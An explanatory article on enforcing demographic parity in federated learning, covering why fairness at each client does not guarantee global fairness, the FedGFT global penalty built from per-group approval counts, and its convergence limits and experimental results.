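# Enforcing demographic parity in federated learning with a global fairness penalty

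## What federated learning and demographic parity are

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that many separate holders keep to themselves. Demographic parity is a fairness standard for models that help make decisions about people. It requires favourable decisions at the same rate in every demographic group, so a lending model, for example, must approve the same share of women as of men. A global fairness penalty is a term in the federated training objective that grows with the difference between the groups' rates, measured over all the holders' data together. It pushes training toward a model with more similar rates.

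Banks and hospitals are the usual motivating examples. Their decisions seriously affect people, and privacy rules often prevent them from pooling their records to train a better model.

### How federated training works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), while working at Google on models for mobile phones. The words people type and the photos they take are good training data, but they are private and often large, so the researchers left the data on the phones and moved the training there. They called each participating device a client and the coordinating computer the server. These terms are now also used when the clients are institutions such as banks.

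A model of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Training looks for parameters that make the loss small, the loss being a number that measures how far a prediction falls from the true outcome. Suppose there are K clients, client k holds nₖ records, and all the clients together hold n. The standard federated method, FedAvg (short for Federated Averaging), sets out to minimise

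L(θ) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Lₖ(θ)

where Lₖ(θ) is the average loss over client k's own records and the sum runs over all K clients. A client with a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the weight. The weighted sum therefore equals the plain average loss over every record in the federation, which is also what a developer would minimise in pooled training, with all the data in one place.

Training proceeds in rounds, which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide into five steps. With FedAvg they go like this:

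1. The server selects clients for the round. Phones may qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends the selected clients the current model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data. It splits its records into small batches, computes for each batch the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. It may go over all its data several times.
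4. Each client returns its new parameters θₖ, without any records, and the server averages them in proportion to the clients' numbers of records.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

Suppose three banks have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and after local training one parameter is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in their respective models. The server weights each value by the bank's share of the records, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.33, whereas a plain average would give 0.50. The largest bank has most of the influence, whatever the demographic mix of its customers. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, list this weighting among the ways federated training can add to bias, because the clients with the most data may not resemble the wider population.

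If every client took a single gradient step on all of its data, the weighted average of their models would exactly match one step of pooled training, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Phones have spare computing power but slow connections, so FedAvg lets clients take many steps between averages. McMahan and colleagues found that this extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They also found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad model if the networks had started training from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same parameters, the average had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, every client starts each round from the same shared model.

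The guarantee is weaker when the clients' data differ (heterogeneity). One client's average loss can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all clients, and many steps toward a good local model may lead away from a good shared one. Differences in demographic mix matter most for fairness. For example, one bank's customers may be mostly women and another's mostly men.

### Who the clients are

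Kairouz and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" federations of phones and similar hardware from "cross-silo" federations of organisations. A cross-device federation can have up to ten billion clients. In a typical mobile application, the server selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, at least 5% drop out before finishing, and any given phone will probably take part only once. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients. They are almost always reachable, and each can take part in every round and keep information from one round to the next.

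The two settings also differ in whom the model affects. Phone users supply the data and are affected by the model themselves, while a bank or hospital uses the shared model to make decisions about its customers or patients (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025, *Fairness in Federated Learning*). This is one reason researchers have studied demographic parity mostly with organisations as clients. Another is that a phone usually holds the data of one person, who belongs to one group, so a single device cannot compare rates between groups.

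Federated models that affect decisions about people have begun to be used in practice, mainly against fraud. In February 2025, six South Korean banks were taking part in a project to build a shared model against voice phishing (phone scams that trick people into handing over money), according to The Korea Times' *6 banks to integrate AI systems into joint model* (2025). The Financial Security Institute, the security organisation for the country's financial sector, led the project. In June 2026, the institute announced a voice-phishing model that it had built by federated learning with KakaoBank, Toss Bank and K-Bank. The banks were to start using it in July, and Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute and Three Internet-Only Banks Join Forces* reported that it improved detection by up to 205%. If such a model flagged older customers' legitimate transactions more often than younger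 customers', that would be the sort of difference fairness measures are meant to expose.

Elsewhere, the evidence is still experimental. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 financial institutions in which a federated model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The trials used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift left real ones for a second phase. Fairness research relies largely on simulated clients, which researchers create by splitting a standard dataset. Of the 121 papers that Taik and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% reported tests on data from the intended field of application.

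### Scores, decisions and the parity gap

A sensitive attribute is a recorded characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that could be a basis for discrimination. People with the same value of the attribute form a group. When there are two groups, A = 0 usually denotes members of one and A = 1 members of the other.

For each person, the model outputs a score between 0 and 1. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, treat this score as the predicted probability that the true outcome Y is 1, for instance that an applicant will repay a loan. Comparing the score with a threshold gives the decision, Ŷ. With the common threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.62 gives Ŷ = 1, an approval, and a score of 0.48 gives Ŷ = 0. A cautious lender could set a higher threshold, which could change the decisions for the same scores.

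Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

that is, when the probability of a favourable decision is the same in both groups. The parity gap measures the distance from this ideal:

parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) |

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for loans, and the model approves 300 of the men and 120 of the women. The approval rates are 300/600 = 0.50 and 120/400 = 0.30, so the parity gap is 0.20. To close it without changing any decision about the men, the model would have to approve 80 more women. A gap of 0 means parity, and a gap of 1 means the model approves everyone in one group and no one in the other. When the data come from several clients, the global parity gap is the gap over all their data together, and a client's local parity gap is the gap within its own data.

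The formula for demographic parity does not include the true outcome Y, so it does not consider whether the applicants would repay. Salazar and colleagues report the common criticism that demographic parity ignores individual merit, and the reply that it suits cases where the aim is equal representation or correcting a systemic bias.

Equal opportunity, another common standard, uses the true outcome, unlike demographic parity. It compares the groups' approval rates only among people for whom Y = 1, who in the loan example are those who would repay. Suppose 360 of the men and 144 of the women would repay, and the 300 men and 120 women approved include 270 of those men and 108 of those women. Both rates are 75%, so equal opportunity holds while the parity gap remains 0.20. Equal performance across clients compares clients instead of groups, and means that the model is about as accurate for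 one bank or phone as for another, whatever groups each contains.

Papers on federated learning use "fairness" for all of this and more. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven notions, several of which concern the clients' interests, such as rewarding each client in proportion to its contribution. To interpret a claim that a federated method is "fair", readers therefore need to know which notion its designers measured.

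### A fairness penalty in pooled training

Developers can pursue parity before training, by resampling or relabelling the data, or afterwards, by giving the groups different thresholds. A penalty works during training. In the pooled setting, where one party holds all the records, the standard approach is to minimise

L(θ) + λ · J(parity gap of θ)

in place of the loss alone. J is some function that grows with the gap, in the simplest case the gap itself, and λ, the penalty strength, sets how much the gap counts against the prediction loss. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and ordinary training remains.

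λ sets how heavily the parity gap counts relative to the loss. Suppose one candidate model has a loss of 0.40 and a parity gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.42 and a gap of 0.05. If the penalty is the gap itself, their totals at λ = 0.1 are 0.420 and 0.425, so the first model is preferred. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 0.500 and 0.445, so the second is preferred. The preference switches at λ ≈ 0.13, where the 0.15 reduction in the gap offsets the 0.02 increase in loss.

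The parity gap has no useful gradient for training, because a decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A tiny change in the parameters moves every score a little but usually changes no decisions, so the gap stays the same. Wang and colleagues use the common remedy of replacing the decision with the score, so that the penalty compares the groups' average scores. If the men in the example average 0.52 and the women 0.41, the penalty is based on the difference of 0.11, and each training step tends to raise the women's scores relative to the men's, by an amount that depends on the prediction loss and λ.

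The difference in average scores only approximates the parity gap. Four people with scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 have the same average as four with 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, but a threshold of 0.5 approves one person in the first group and three in the second, which is a parity gap of 0.50. It therefore makes sense to train with the difference in average scores but report the gap in actual decisions.

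### What no party in a federation holds

All of this assumes that whoever runs the training has every record, with its sensitive attribute, and can compute both groups' rates or average scores whenever the parameters change. No party in a federation can do this. The server has the model but neither the records nor the sensitive attributes. Each bank knows the approval rate among its own female customers, but the rate among all women in the federation also depends on other banks' customers, whose records it cannot see. Some clients have members of only one group, so even their local parity gap is undefined.

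The prediction loss is an average over records, so each client can compute its share and the server can add up the shares without anyone seeing all the records. The parity gap cannot be split up this way. Wang and colleagues proved that, in general, no weighted sum of the clients' local gaps gives the global gap, so a server that collected every local gap still could not calculate the global gap it needs for the penalty. Every local gap could even be zero while the shared model had a large gap over the whole population.

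## Why fairness at every client does not make the shared model fair

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college whose two departments are the clients. Department A receives applications from 90 women and 10 men and admits 20% of each group. Department B receives applications from 10 women and 90 men and admits 80% of each group.

| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
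|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Whole college | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Both local parity gaps are zero, yet the college admits 26% of its female applicants and 74% of its male applicants, a global parity gap of 0.48. Most of the women applied to the department that rejects most applicants, while most of the men applied to the one that admits most. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data can vanish or reverse in the whole.

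A group's overall rate is the average of its rates at the clients, weighted by the share of the group's members at each client. For the women this gives 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26, and for the men 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.74. The departments' rates are the same in both sums, and only the weights differ. If every client approves both groups at the same rate, the global gap is therefore

global gap = | Σₖ (wₖ − mₖ) · rₖ |

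where rₖ is client k's approval rate, wₖ is the share of all women who are at client k, and mₖ is the share of all men who are there. With two clients, this is the difference in shares times the difference in approval rates, here 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The gap would disappear if women and men applied to the departments in the same proportions, or if both departments admitted the same percentage.

A single shared model could easily produce these rates, for instance because the applicants to department B have better grades. Local fair training would not change the rates, because each department's penalty on its own parity gap would already be zero, however large λ is. The departments also could not close the gap by favouring women while admitting as many people as before. Even if A gave all 20 of its places to women and B admitted all ten of its female applicants, the college would admit only 30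 women and 70 men. With these applicants, parity is possible only if the two departments' admission rates are within 20 percentage points of each other.

### What local gaps reveal about the global gap

Wang and colleagues proved that the global gap can be almost any size even when the gap at every client is zero. In their construction, one client approves everyone and holds nearly all of one group, while the other clients approve no one and hold nearly all of the other group. For example, if a bank with 999 male customers and one female customer approves everyone, and a bank with 999 women and one man approves no one, neither bank has a local gap, but 99.9% of the men and 0.1% of the women get a loan.

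A model can also have no global gap and a large gap at every client. Hamman and Dutta (2023) give a simple case in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*. Two banks have the same mix of men and women, and the model approves only the men at one bank and only the women at the other, so both local gaps are 1. If the banks are the same size, half of all men and half of all women get a loan, and the global gap is zero. This can happen even if the model doesn't know which bank an applicant uses, because it can select by income if the men have much higher incomes at one bank and the women do at the other.

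The admissions example also shows that no weighted sum of local gaps can give the global gap, because local gaps of zero would always add up to a global gap of zero. The result also holds for equal opportunity and for calibration, which requires that a favourable prediction be equally reliable for both groups.

Hamman and Dutta went further and separated the sources of the two kinds of unfairness. They measured unfairness by mutual information, which is the amount that an observer learns about a person's group from the decision. Parity means zero bits, and with two groups of equal size the maximum is one bit. For local unfairness, they asked how much the decision reveals to an observer who already knows the client. They then split the two quantities as follows:

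global disparity = unique disparity + redundant disparity

local disparity = unique disparity + masked disparity

Unique disparity is the information about a person's group that the model's decision contains and the client's identity does not. If two banks have the same mix of men and women as customers and the model approves every man and no woman, all the disparity is unique, and it counts in full toward both local and global disparity.

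Redundant disparity is information about the sensitive attribute that is contained in both the decision and the client's identity. Suppose 90% of one bank's customers are women, 90% of an equally large bank's customers are men, and the model approves everyone at the mostly male bank and no one at the other. The decision then identifies the bank, which can be used to guess the customer's sex correctly 90% of the time. Local disparity is zero, but global disparity is 0.53 bits, with a parity gap of 0.80. The gap in the admissions example is also entirely redundant.

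Masked disparity is visible only to an observer who knows both the decision and the client, for example when the model favours men at one of two banks and women at the other. It adds to local disparity but not to global disparity.

Even if local fair training removes all the local disparity, the redundant part of the global disparity remains. A model with no global disparity can still have masked disparity at its clients. *LoGoFair* (2025), which corrects a model after training, therefore targets both local and global fairness.

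### When local fairness is nearly enough

If the clients have similar demographic mixes, small local gaps do guarantee a small global gap. Wang and colleagues proved that

global gap ≤ α + β

where α is the largest local gap and β is a coefficient that measures heterogeneity. For demographic parity, let Rₖ be the ratio of women to men at client k and R the ratio over all clients together. Then

β = maxₖ | Rₖ / R − 1 |

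so β is zero when every client has the same mix and grows with the most unusual client's distance from the overall mix. The bound also works for equal opportunity, if the ratios count only people whose true outcome is favourable. It does not work for calibration, because there the relevant ratios depend on the model's own predictions.

The college has 100 female and 100 male applicants, so R = 1. The ratio is 90/10 = 9 in department A and 10/90 ≈ 0.11 in department B. These differ from R by 8 and 0.89, and β is the larger difference, 8. The bound on the global gap is therefore 0 + 8 = 8, which is uninformative because a parity gap can never exceed 1. Swapping women and men gives 8 again.

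The table below applies the bound to two clients of equal size with mirror-image group mixes. The last column shows the largest global gap possible when both local gaps are zero. This gap follows from the earlier formula, and a model reaches it only by approving everyone at one client and no one at the other.

| Women at one client / at the other | β | Largest possible global gap with zero local gaps |
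|---|---|---|
| 51% / 49% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 67% / 33% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 90% / 10% | 8.00 | 0.80 |

The bound is useful near the top of the table. With mixes of 51% and 49% and local gaps of at most 0.02, the global gap cannot exceed about 0.06, so a federation might reasonably settle for local fair training. The bound gives no information with mixes of 67% and 33%, although the true gap cannot exceed 0.33 if the local gaps are zero.

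The bound is this loose partly because β depends on the most unusual client, however small. In a large, otherwise balanced federation, a single branch with nine female customers and one male customer would raise β to about 8, though ten people could hardly affect the global gap. A client with no men makes β infinite. The bound also allows for a model that approves every man. The proof gives α + β × (the men's overall approval rate), which is much tighter for a lender that approves one applicant in ten.

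Wang and colleagues also concluded that, for the global gap to be zero whatever the clients' relative sizes, all clients must approve both groups at one common rate. This condition is sufficient but, contrary to their theorem, not necessary. If each department had equal numbers of female and male applicants, A could admit 20% of each group and B 80%, and the college would still admit women and men at the same rate, however large either department was. This also follows from their own bound, since α and β would both be zero.

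### Why the penalty does not split across clients

If the fairness penalty were a weighted sum over the clients, like the prediction loss, each client could add a penalty computed from its own data, and the server could average the models as usual. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025) proved in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* that a broad class of penalties cannot be written as such a sum.

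Their penalties compare the whole distribution of the model's predictions in one group with the distribution in the other. Let Pₖ⁰ and Pₖ¹ be the two groups' distributions at client k, and let νₖ be the client's share of the data. D is any measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical, and ρ is a function that converts the distance into a penalty and is zero only when the distance is zero. The proposition is that no such D satisfies

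ρ( D( Σₖ νₖ Pₖ⁰ , Σₖ νₖ Pₖ¹ ) ) = Σₖ νₖ · ρ( D( Pₖ⁰ , Pₖ¹ ) )

for all models, client sizes and data. The left side is the penalty on the combined distributions, and the right side is the weighted sum of the same penalty at each client.

Two clients of equal size are enough for the proof. Suppose every woman at one client has a score of 0.3 and every man 0.7, and the scores are reversed at the other client. Over both clients together, half the women and half the men score 0.3, and the rest score 0.7. The combined distributions are identical, so the left side is zero. At each client the distributions differ, so both local penalties are positive, and so is the right side.

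Local fair training can miss a global gap when clients have different demographic mixes. The two clients in this proof can have the same mix, which makes β zero, so small local gaps would guarantee a small global gap. Even then, the local penalties are not equivalent to the global one, because they also penalize differences that cancel out across the federation.

The proposition covers the parity gap because, when predictions are yes-or-no decisions, a group's approval rate fully describes its distribution, so the gap between two groups' rates is zero only when their distributions are identical. The proposition does not strictly cover the difference in average scores, since two different distributions can have the same average. But the example rules out that penalty too, because the averages at each client are 0.3 and 0.7.

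The proposition rules out a penalty that each client computes from its own data alone. A server can avoid this limit by sending every client a number calculated from all the clients' statistics.

Rychener and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial data with ten clients, each with 200 records split equally between two groups. Every record had ten features, centred on +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and these centres were swapped from each client to the next. The true outcome was favourable when the features added up to more than zero. A perfect predictor therefore approves half of each group across all clients, which satisfies global parity, but at any single client it approves about 99.9% of one group and 0.1% of the other.

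They trained logistic regression models, which base their predictions on a weighted sum of the features, with penalty strengths up to 100. Their global penalty achieved global parity even at low strengths and kept the model accurate at high ones, as pooled training did. The local penalty distorted the model, and reducing the clients' local gaps did not necessarily reduce the global gap. The researchers designed the data so that local and global parity would conflict. The test shows that a local penalty can reduce accuracy without reducing the global gap, but it does not measure how often real clients differ in this way.

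### How local fair training compares with pooled training

A local penalty may still be better than no federation at all. Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, compared the smallest global gaps that three approaches can reach:

- **Averaging separately trained models.** Each client finds the most accurate model whose local gap is within a chosen tolerance. The clients train only once, and the combined model approves an applicant with the average of the probabilities from the clients' models.
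- **Local fair training inside FedAvg.** The clients train over many rounds. The result is the most accurate single model whose gap is within the tolerance at every client.
- **Pooled fair training.** One party holds all the data and finds the most accurate model whose global gap is within the tolerance.

The analysis uses a simple setting with two groups, the same amount of data at every client, and a single numerical feature, x, for each person. The probability of a favourable true outcome rises with x in the same way for everyone. The model may use the sensitive attribute, so it can set different thresholds for the two groups. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, which removes errors due to small samples.

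Pooled fair training can always reach a global gap of zero. Local fair training inside FedAvg can too if the group proportions are the same at every client. The global gap is then the absolute value of the average of the clients' signed differences between the groups, so if every client's gap is at most 0.01, the global gap is too. Averaging separately trained models has no such guarantee, because each model is fair only on the data of the client that trained it, but the combined model applies it to everyone.

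Zeng and colleagues give an example with two clients, here called North and South, that each have equal numbers of two groups, here called women and men. At North, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 70 for both groups. At South, the standard deviation is 1, and the mean is 3 for women and −1 for men. Without any fairness requirement, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone with x above 0.

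That rule is already fair at North, so North adopts it. At South it would approve 99.9% of women and 15.9% of men. To eliminate its local gap, South raises the threshold for women to 2 and lowers it for men to −2, which approves 84% of each group. The combined model uses both sets of thresholds at both clients, so its global gap is the average of four differences between women's and men's approval rates:

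| Model | Difference at North | Difference at South |
|---|---|---|
| North's | 0 | +0.84 |
| South's | −0.02 | 0 |

The average is 0.82 / 4 ≈ 0.20. Zeng and colleagues report a minimum of about 0.21, which matches their approximation that omits the small negative term. No choice of tolerances gives a smaller gap, because North's model is the same at every tolerance and a looser tolerance at South would only increase the gap. Zeng and colleagues' general theorem requires the unconstrained rule to favour opposite groups at the two clients, whereas here it favours neither group at North, but the calculation does not depend on that condition.

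Local fair training inside FedAvg can do worse than pooled training when group proportions differ across clients. The formal proof uses the extreme case where every client holds members of only one group. No client then has a local gap to limit, so the fairness requirement has no effect and FedAvg produces the ordinary unconstrained model. If that model has a global gap, local fair training cannot reduce it, while pooled training can reduce it to zero. Zeng and colleagues note that this shortfall occurs for some data distributions, not all.

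The ordering is therefore only partly proved, because FedAvg's advantage over separate training is proved for equal group proportions but only conjectured for unequal ones. More importantly, the theorems cover only the smallest gap each approach can reach, not accuracy. A model that approves everyone has no parity gap, so a gap of zero means little by itself. The practical question is how accurate the model can be at a given gap.

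Zeng and colleagues made that comparison numerically. With two clients and normally distributed data, pooled training had the best trade-off between accuracy and parity, followed by local fair training inside FedAvg and then separate training. The differences between methods grew as the clients' group proportions diverged. With three clients, separate training was more accurate than local fair training inside FedAvg but could not reach as small a parity gap.

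The result for FedAvg also assumes that it finds the best model within the clients' tolerances. The convergence theorem behind this assumption requires, among other things, a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally do not have. In experiments with small neural networks on the Adult dataset of personal incomes, the average gap was 0.034 with separate training and 0.123 with local fair training inside FedAvg. This is the reverse of the predicted order, though the results varied widely between runs. Pooled fair training had the smallest gap, 0.010.

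## Building a global penalty from per-group counts

FedGFT (federated learning with globally fair training) brings federated learning closer to fair training on pooled data by having the server calculate the global demographic parity gap in every round, without collecting the clients' records. Wang and colleagues published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Each client sends the server a statistic calculated from its counts of favourable predictions in each group. The server combines these statistics and sends every client the same number, which sets the direction and strength of the fairness correction for that round.

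### A signed gap that adds up

No weighted sum of local gaps gives the global gap, but the counts behind those gaps do add up. Suppose the model approves Uₖ women and Vₖ men at client k, which holds nₖ records. Let p be the women's share of all records in the federation and q the men's share. The client computes

Fₖ = Uₖ / (nₖ · p) − Vₖ / (nₖ · q)

and the server forms the weighted sum

G = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ

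In this sum nₖ cancels, so the women's term for client k becomes Uₖ / (n · p). The number of women in the whole federation is n · p, so adding these terms over all clients gives the women's overall approval rate. The men's terms likewise add up to the men's rate. G is therefore the global parity gap, the women's rate minus the men's, and its sign shows which group the model favours.

In the admissions example, each department has 100 applicants and half of all applicants are women. Both p and q are 0.5, and every count is divided by 100 × 0.5 = 50.

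| Department | Women's term | Men's term | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 / 50 = 0.36 | 2 / 50 = 0.04 | 0.32 |
| B | 8 / 50 = 0.16 | 72 / 50 = 1.44 | −1.28 |

The departments are the same size, so G = 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × (−1.28) = −0.48. This matches the college's admission rate for women (26%) minus its rate for men (74%).

A single Fₖ does not measure how fair a client is. Each department admits women and men at equal rates, yet Fₖ is positive for department A because it has most of the women, and negative for department B because it has most of the men. B's value is below −1, which is impossible for a difference between two rates.

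The method needs p and q to stay the same while the model changes. They do for demographic parity, so each client can report its counts of women and men once, before training starts. Like the bound on the global gap, FedGFT works for equal opportunity but not for calibration.

### One constant for every client

The global fairness penalty is J(|G|), where J might be the gap itself or its square. To penalise G, each client needs to know how a small change in G would change the penalty. The server computes this as

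C = J′(|G|) · sign(G)

where J′ is the slope of J and sign(G) is +1 or −1. For a squared penalty, C = 2G. Client k then trains on

Lₖ(θ) + λ · C · Fₖ(θ)

in place of its prediction loss alone. During this training C is a fixed number, while Fₖ changes with the client's parameters.

Wang and colleagues add two steps to an ordinary federated round, after the server has sent out the model and before the clients train:

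1. Each selected client applies the model to its records and reports Fₖ.
2. The server adds up the reports, computes C and sends it to the clients.

After local training, the server can combine the models with FedAvg or another federated algorithm.

Each client sends and receives only one extra number, but it must wait for C before it can start training. *Fairness-aware Reweighting in Federated Learning*, by Andrey, Erraji and Perrot, discusses a way to avoid such a wait in a related method. The clients could send their statistics with their updated models, and the server would use them in the next round. The correction would then be based on an older model.

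### Why the average is the right gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of the global penalty is

∇J(|G|) = J′(|G|) · sign(G) · ∇G = C · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · ∇Fₖ

Suppose every client starts from the same parameters θ and takes one step of size η on all its records. Client k arrives at θ − η(∇Lₖ + λC∇Fₖ), and the server's weighted average is

θ − η · [ Σₖ (nₖ / n) ∇Lₖ + λC · Σₖ (nₖ / n) ∇Fₖ ]

The bracket contains the gradient of the prediction loss over all the data plus λ times the gradient of the global penalty, so the federated update is the same as the one pooled training would make.

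This is consistent with the proof that a global penalty cannot be split across clients, because each client also uses p, q and C, which contain information from all the other clients. Rychener and colleagues give the same reason why their own method, which sends every client a sample of the federation's predictions, does not contradict their proposition.

The clients' added terms also do not sum to the penalty itself. In the admissions example with a squared penalty, C is 2 × (−0.48) = −0.96, so the weighted sum of C · Fₖ is −0.96 × (−0.48) = 0.46, twice the penalty of 0.48² = 0.23. This does not affect gradient descent, which uses only the gradients, and those match.

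Each client needs the constant because it cannot tell from its own Fₖ which way to adjust its scores. If department A tried to reduce its F from 0.32 to zero, it would lower women's scores or raise men's, and the college's gap would grow.

### One round at the college

If the admission rates in the example are treated as average scores, as FedGFT does in training, then with C = −0.96, department A minimises L_A − 0.96λ · F_A and department B minimises L_B − 0.96λ · F_B. Each can reduce its added term by increasing its F, which means higher scores for women and lower scores for men.

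In practice, a client adds a small term to each record's loss. Fₖ is an average over the client's records, with each woman's score divided by p and each man's by −q. The client therefore adds λC/p times the score to each woman's loss, here −1.92λ times the score, and adds 1.92λ times the score to each man's loss. Wang and colleagues describe this as a one-line change to the clients' training code. The method also suits training in small batches, because the term added for one person does not depend on who else is in the batch.

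Suppose the round raises women's average score by 0.05 in each department and lowers men's by the same amount. The women's averages are then 0.25 in A and 0.85 in B, and the men's are 0.15 and 0.75. This gives F_A = 0.42 and F_B = −1.18, so G = −0.38 and the next round's constant is −0.76. The correction weakens as the gap closes. Each department now has a local gap of 0.10 in favour of women, which a local penalty would have opposed.

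### The group-proportion correction

Fₖ differs from a signed local gap only in its denominators. A local gap divides the number of approved women by the client's own number of women, nₖ · pₖ, where pₖ is the women's share of the client's records. Fₖ divides it by nₖ · p instead. It follows that

Fₖ = (pₖ / p) · (women's approval rate at k) − (qₖ / q) · (men's approval rate at k)

The ratio pₖ / p is the group-proportion correction for women, and qₖ / q is the correction for men. Women make up 90% of department A's applicants and 50% of the college's, so their correction in A is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. In department B it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The men's corrections are 0.2 in A and 1.8 in B. Department A's value is therefore 1.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.32, as before.

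The correction gives every woman the same influence wherever she applied. Each of the 90 women in department A has a weight of 1/90 in the women's rate there, while each of the ten in department B has a weight of 1/10. If the departments penalised their uncorrected local gaps and the server averaged the results equally, a woman in B would count nine times as much as a woman in A. The correction multiplies the weights by 1.8 in A and 0.2 in B, which makes both 0.02. After the server gives each department a weight of one half, every woman counts for 0.01, her share of the college's 100 female applicants.

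Rychener and colleagues use the same ratio, and their server needs only each client's number of records per group to compute it. The correction makes the penalty fit the whole population, whatever the clients' sizes and group mixes.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues proved that FedGFT converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the whole objective (loss plus penalty) is zero. This point may not be the best model. The theorem assumes that in each round, each client takes a single gradient step on a random batch of its records, and the server averages the models of a random subset of clients. If the step size in round t shrinks as 1/√t, the smallest expected squared gradient over T rounds is at most on the order of log(T)/√T.

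One of the assumptions requires the clients' average squared gradient to be at most a constant times the squared gradient of the whole objective. At a stationary point of the whole objective, every client's gradient must then also be zero, which will seldom happen when clients have different data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the federations that most need a global penalty.

FedGFT as usually run also departs from the theorem because clients take many steps per round, while C is exact only for the first. In the example, the gap moved from −0.48 to −0.38 during the round, so by the last step the clients were using −0.96 instead of the correct −0.76. If the local steps had closed the gap completely, the clients would have kept raising women's scores until the next round, because the added term does not level off at parity.

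Wang and colleagues compared one, two and five passes over each client's data per round on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and found little difference. This was a mild test, because with about 600 records per client and batches of 256, five passes are at most about 15 steps. Rychener and colleagues proved convergence with several local steps for their own penalty, which has a similar structure. Their proof relies on the error in the correction disappearing at the start of each round, when the server collects new statistics.

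Andrey and colleagues got worse results with Fed-FairGrad, which changes each group's weight in the loss and holds the weights fixed for a full pass over the data. They trained it for 500 rounds with five clients on US census records. The models trained for demographic parity were fair but at most 66% accurate, compared with more than 78% for FedAvg in most settings. A model that predicts the majority label for everyone would be 60.8% accurate.

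Andrey and colleagues suspect the failure occurred because some weights became negative, which makes the clients' objectives non-convex and can send local models in very different directions. When they changed the loss to keep it convex, accuracy was above 75% in 14 of 16 settings. They still updated the weights only once per round, so outdated weights were probably not the main cause. They did not test FedGFT, but its added score terms can also make a client's objective non-convex, so a similar failure is possible when λ is large.

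Partial participation causes a different error. The theorem allows a random subset of clients to train, but the proof treats C as exact. In the published algorithm, the server computes C from the selected clients only. If only department A took part in a round, the server would calculate G as 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 and C as 0.32. C would have the wrong sign, so A would lower women's scores. A server could avoid this by collecting Fₖ from every client and selecting a subset only for training, which is easy with a few banks but much harder with millions of phones.

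The theorem also concerns the gap in average scores, so it does not guarantee parity in the decisions.

The proof requires a smooth penalty, but the absolute gap is not differentiable at zero. The table compares the constants for the two penalties.

| Signed gap G | C if the penalty is the gap | C if the penalty is the squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.48 | −1 | −0.96 |
| −0.10 | −1 | −0.20 |
| −0.01 | −1 | −0.02 |
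| +0.01 | +1 | +0.02 |

With the plain gap, a difference of one percentage point triggers as strong a correction as a difference of 48 points. Training then tends to overshoot, the sign of C flips, and the next round corrects just as strongly in the other direction. The squared penalty avoids this because its correction shrinks as the gap approaches zero, which may also leave a small gap.

On COMPAS, the average gap was 0.26 to 0.35 percentage points with the plain penalty, depending on heterogeneity, and 0.47 to 0.72 points with the squared penalty. Wang and colleagues did not consider the differences statistically significant. They found training much more stable with the squared penalty and recommend it in general, although their main experiments used the plain penalty.

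### Clients with only one group

FedGFT can use a client whose records all belong to women, even though a local gap cannot be computed without men. For such a client, the men's term is zero and the women's term is Uₖ / (nₖ · p), which is defined as long as there are women somewhere in the federation. The client uses C to determine whether to raise or lower its scores.

Wang and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, where the groups are men and women:

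| Training | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, mixed clients | 65.7 | 8.0 |
| FedGFT, mixed clients | 65.0 | 0.4 |
| FedGFT, single-group clients, λ = 10 | 62.5 | 2.8 |
| FedGFT, single-group clients, λ = 20 | 61.1 | 1.8 |
| FedGFT, single-group clients, λ = 100 | 53.0 | 0.9 |

The method still reduces the gap, but reaching parity lowers accuracy far more than it does with mixed clients. At λ = 100 the model is little better than random guessing. Local training is a likely reason. A client with only women trains for the whole round on a loss that moves all its scores in one direction, while a client with only men trains on a loss that moves them in the other, so the two models drift apart before the server averages them.

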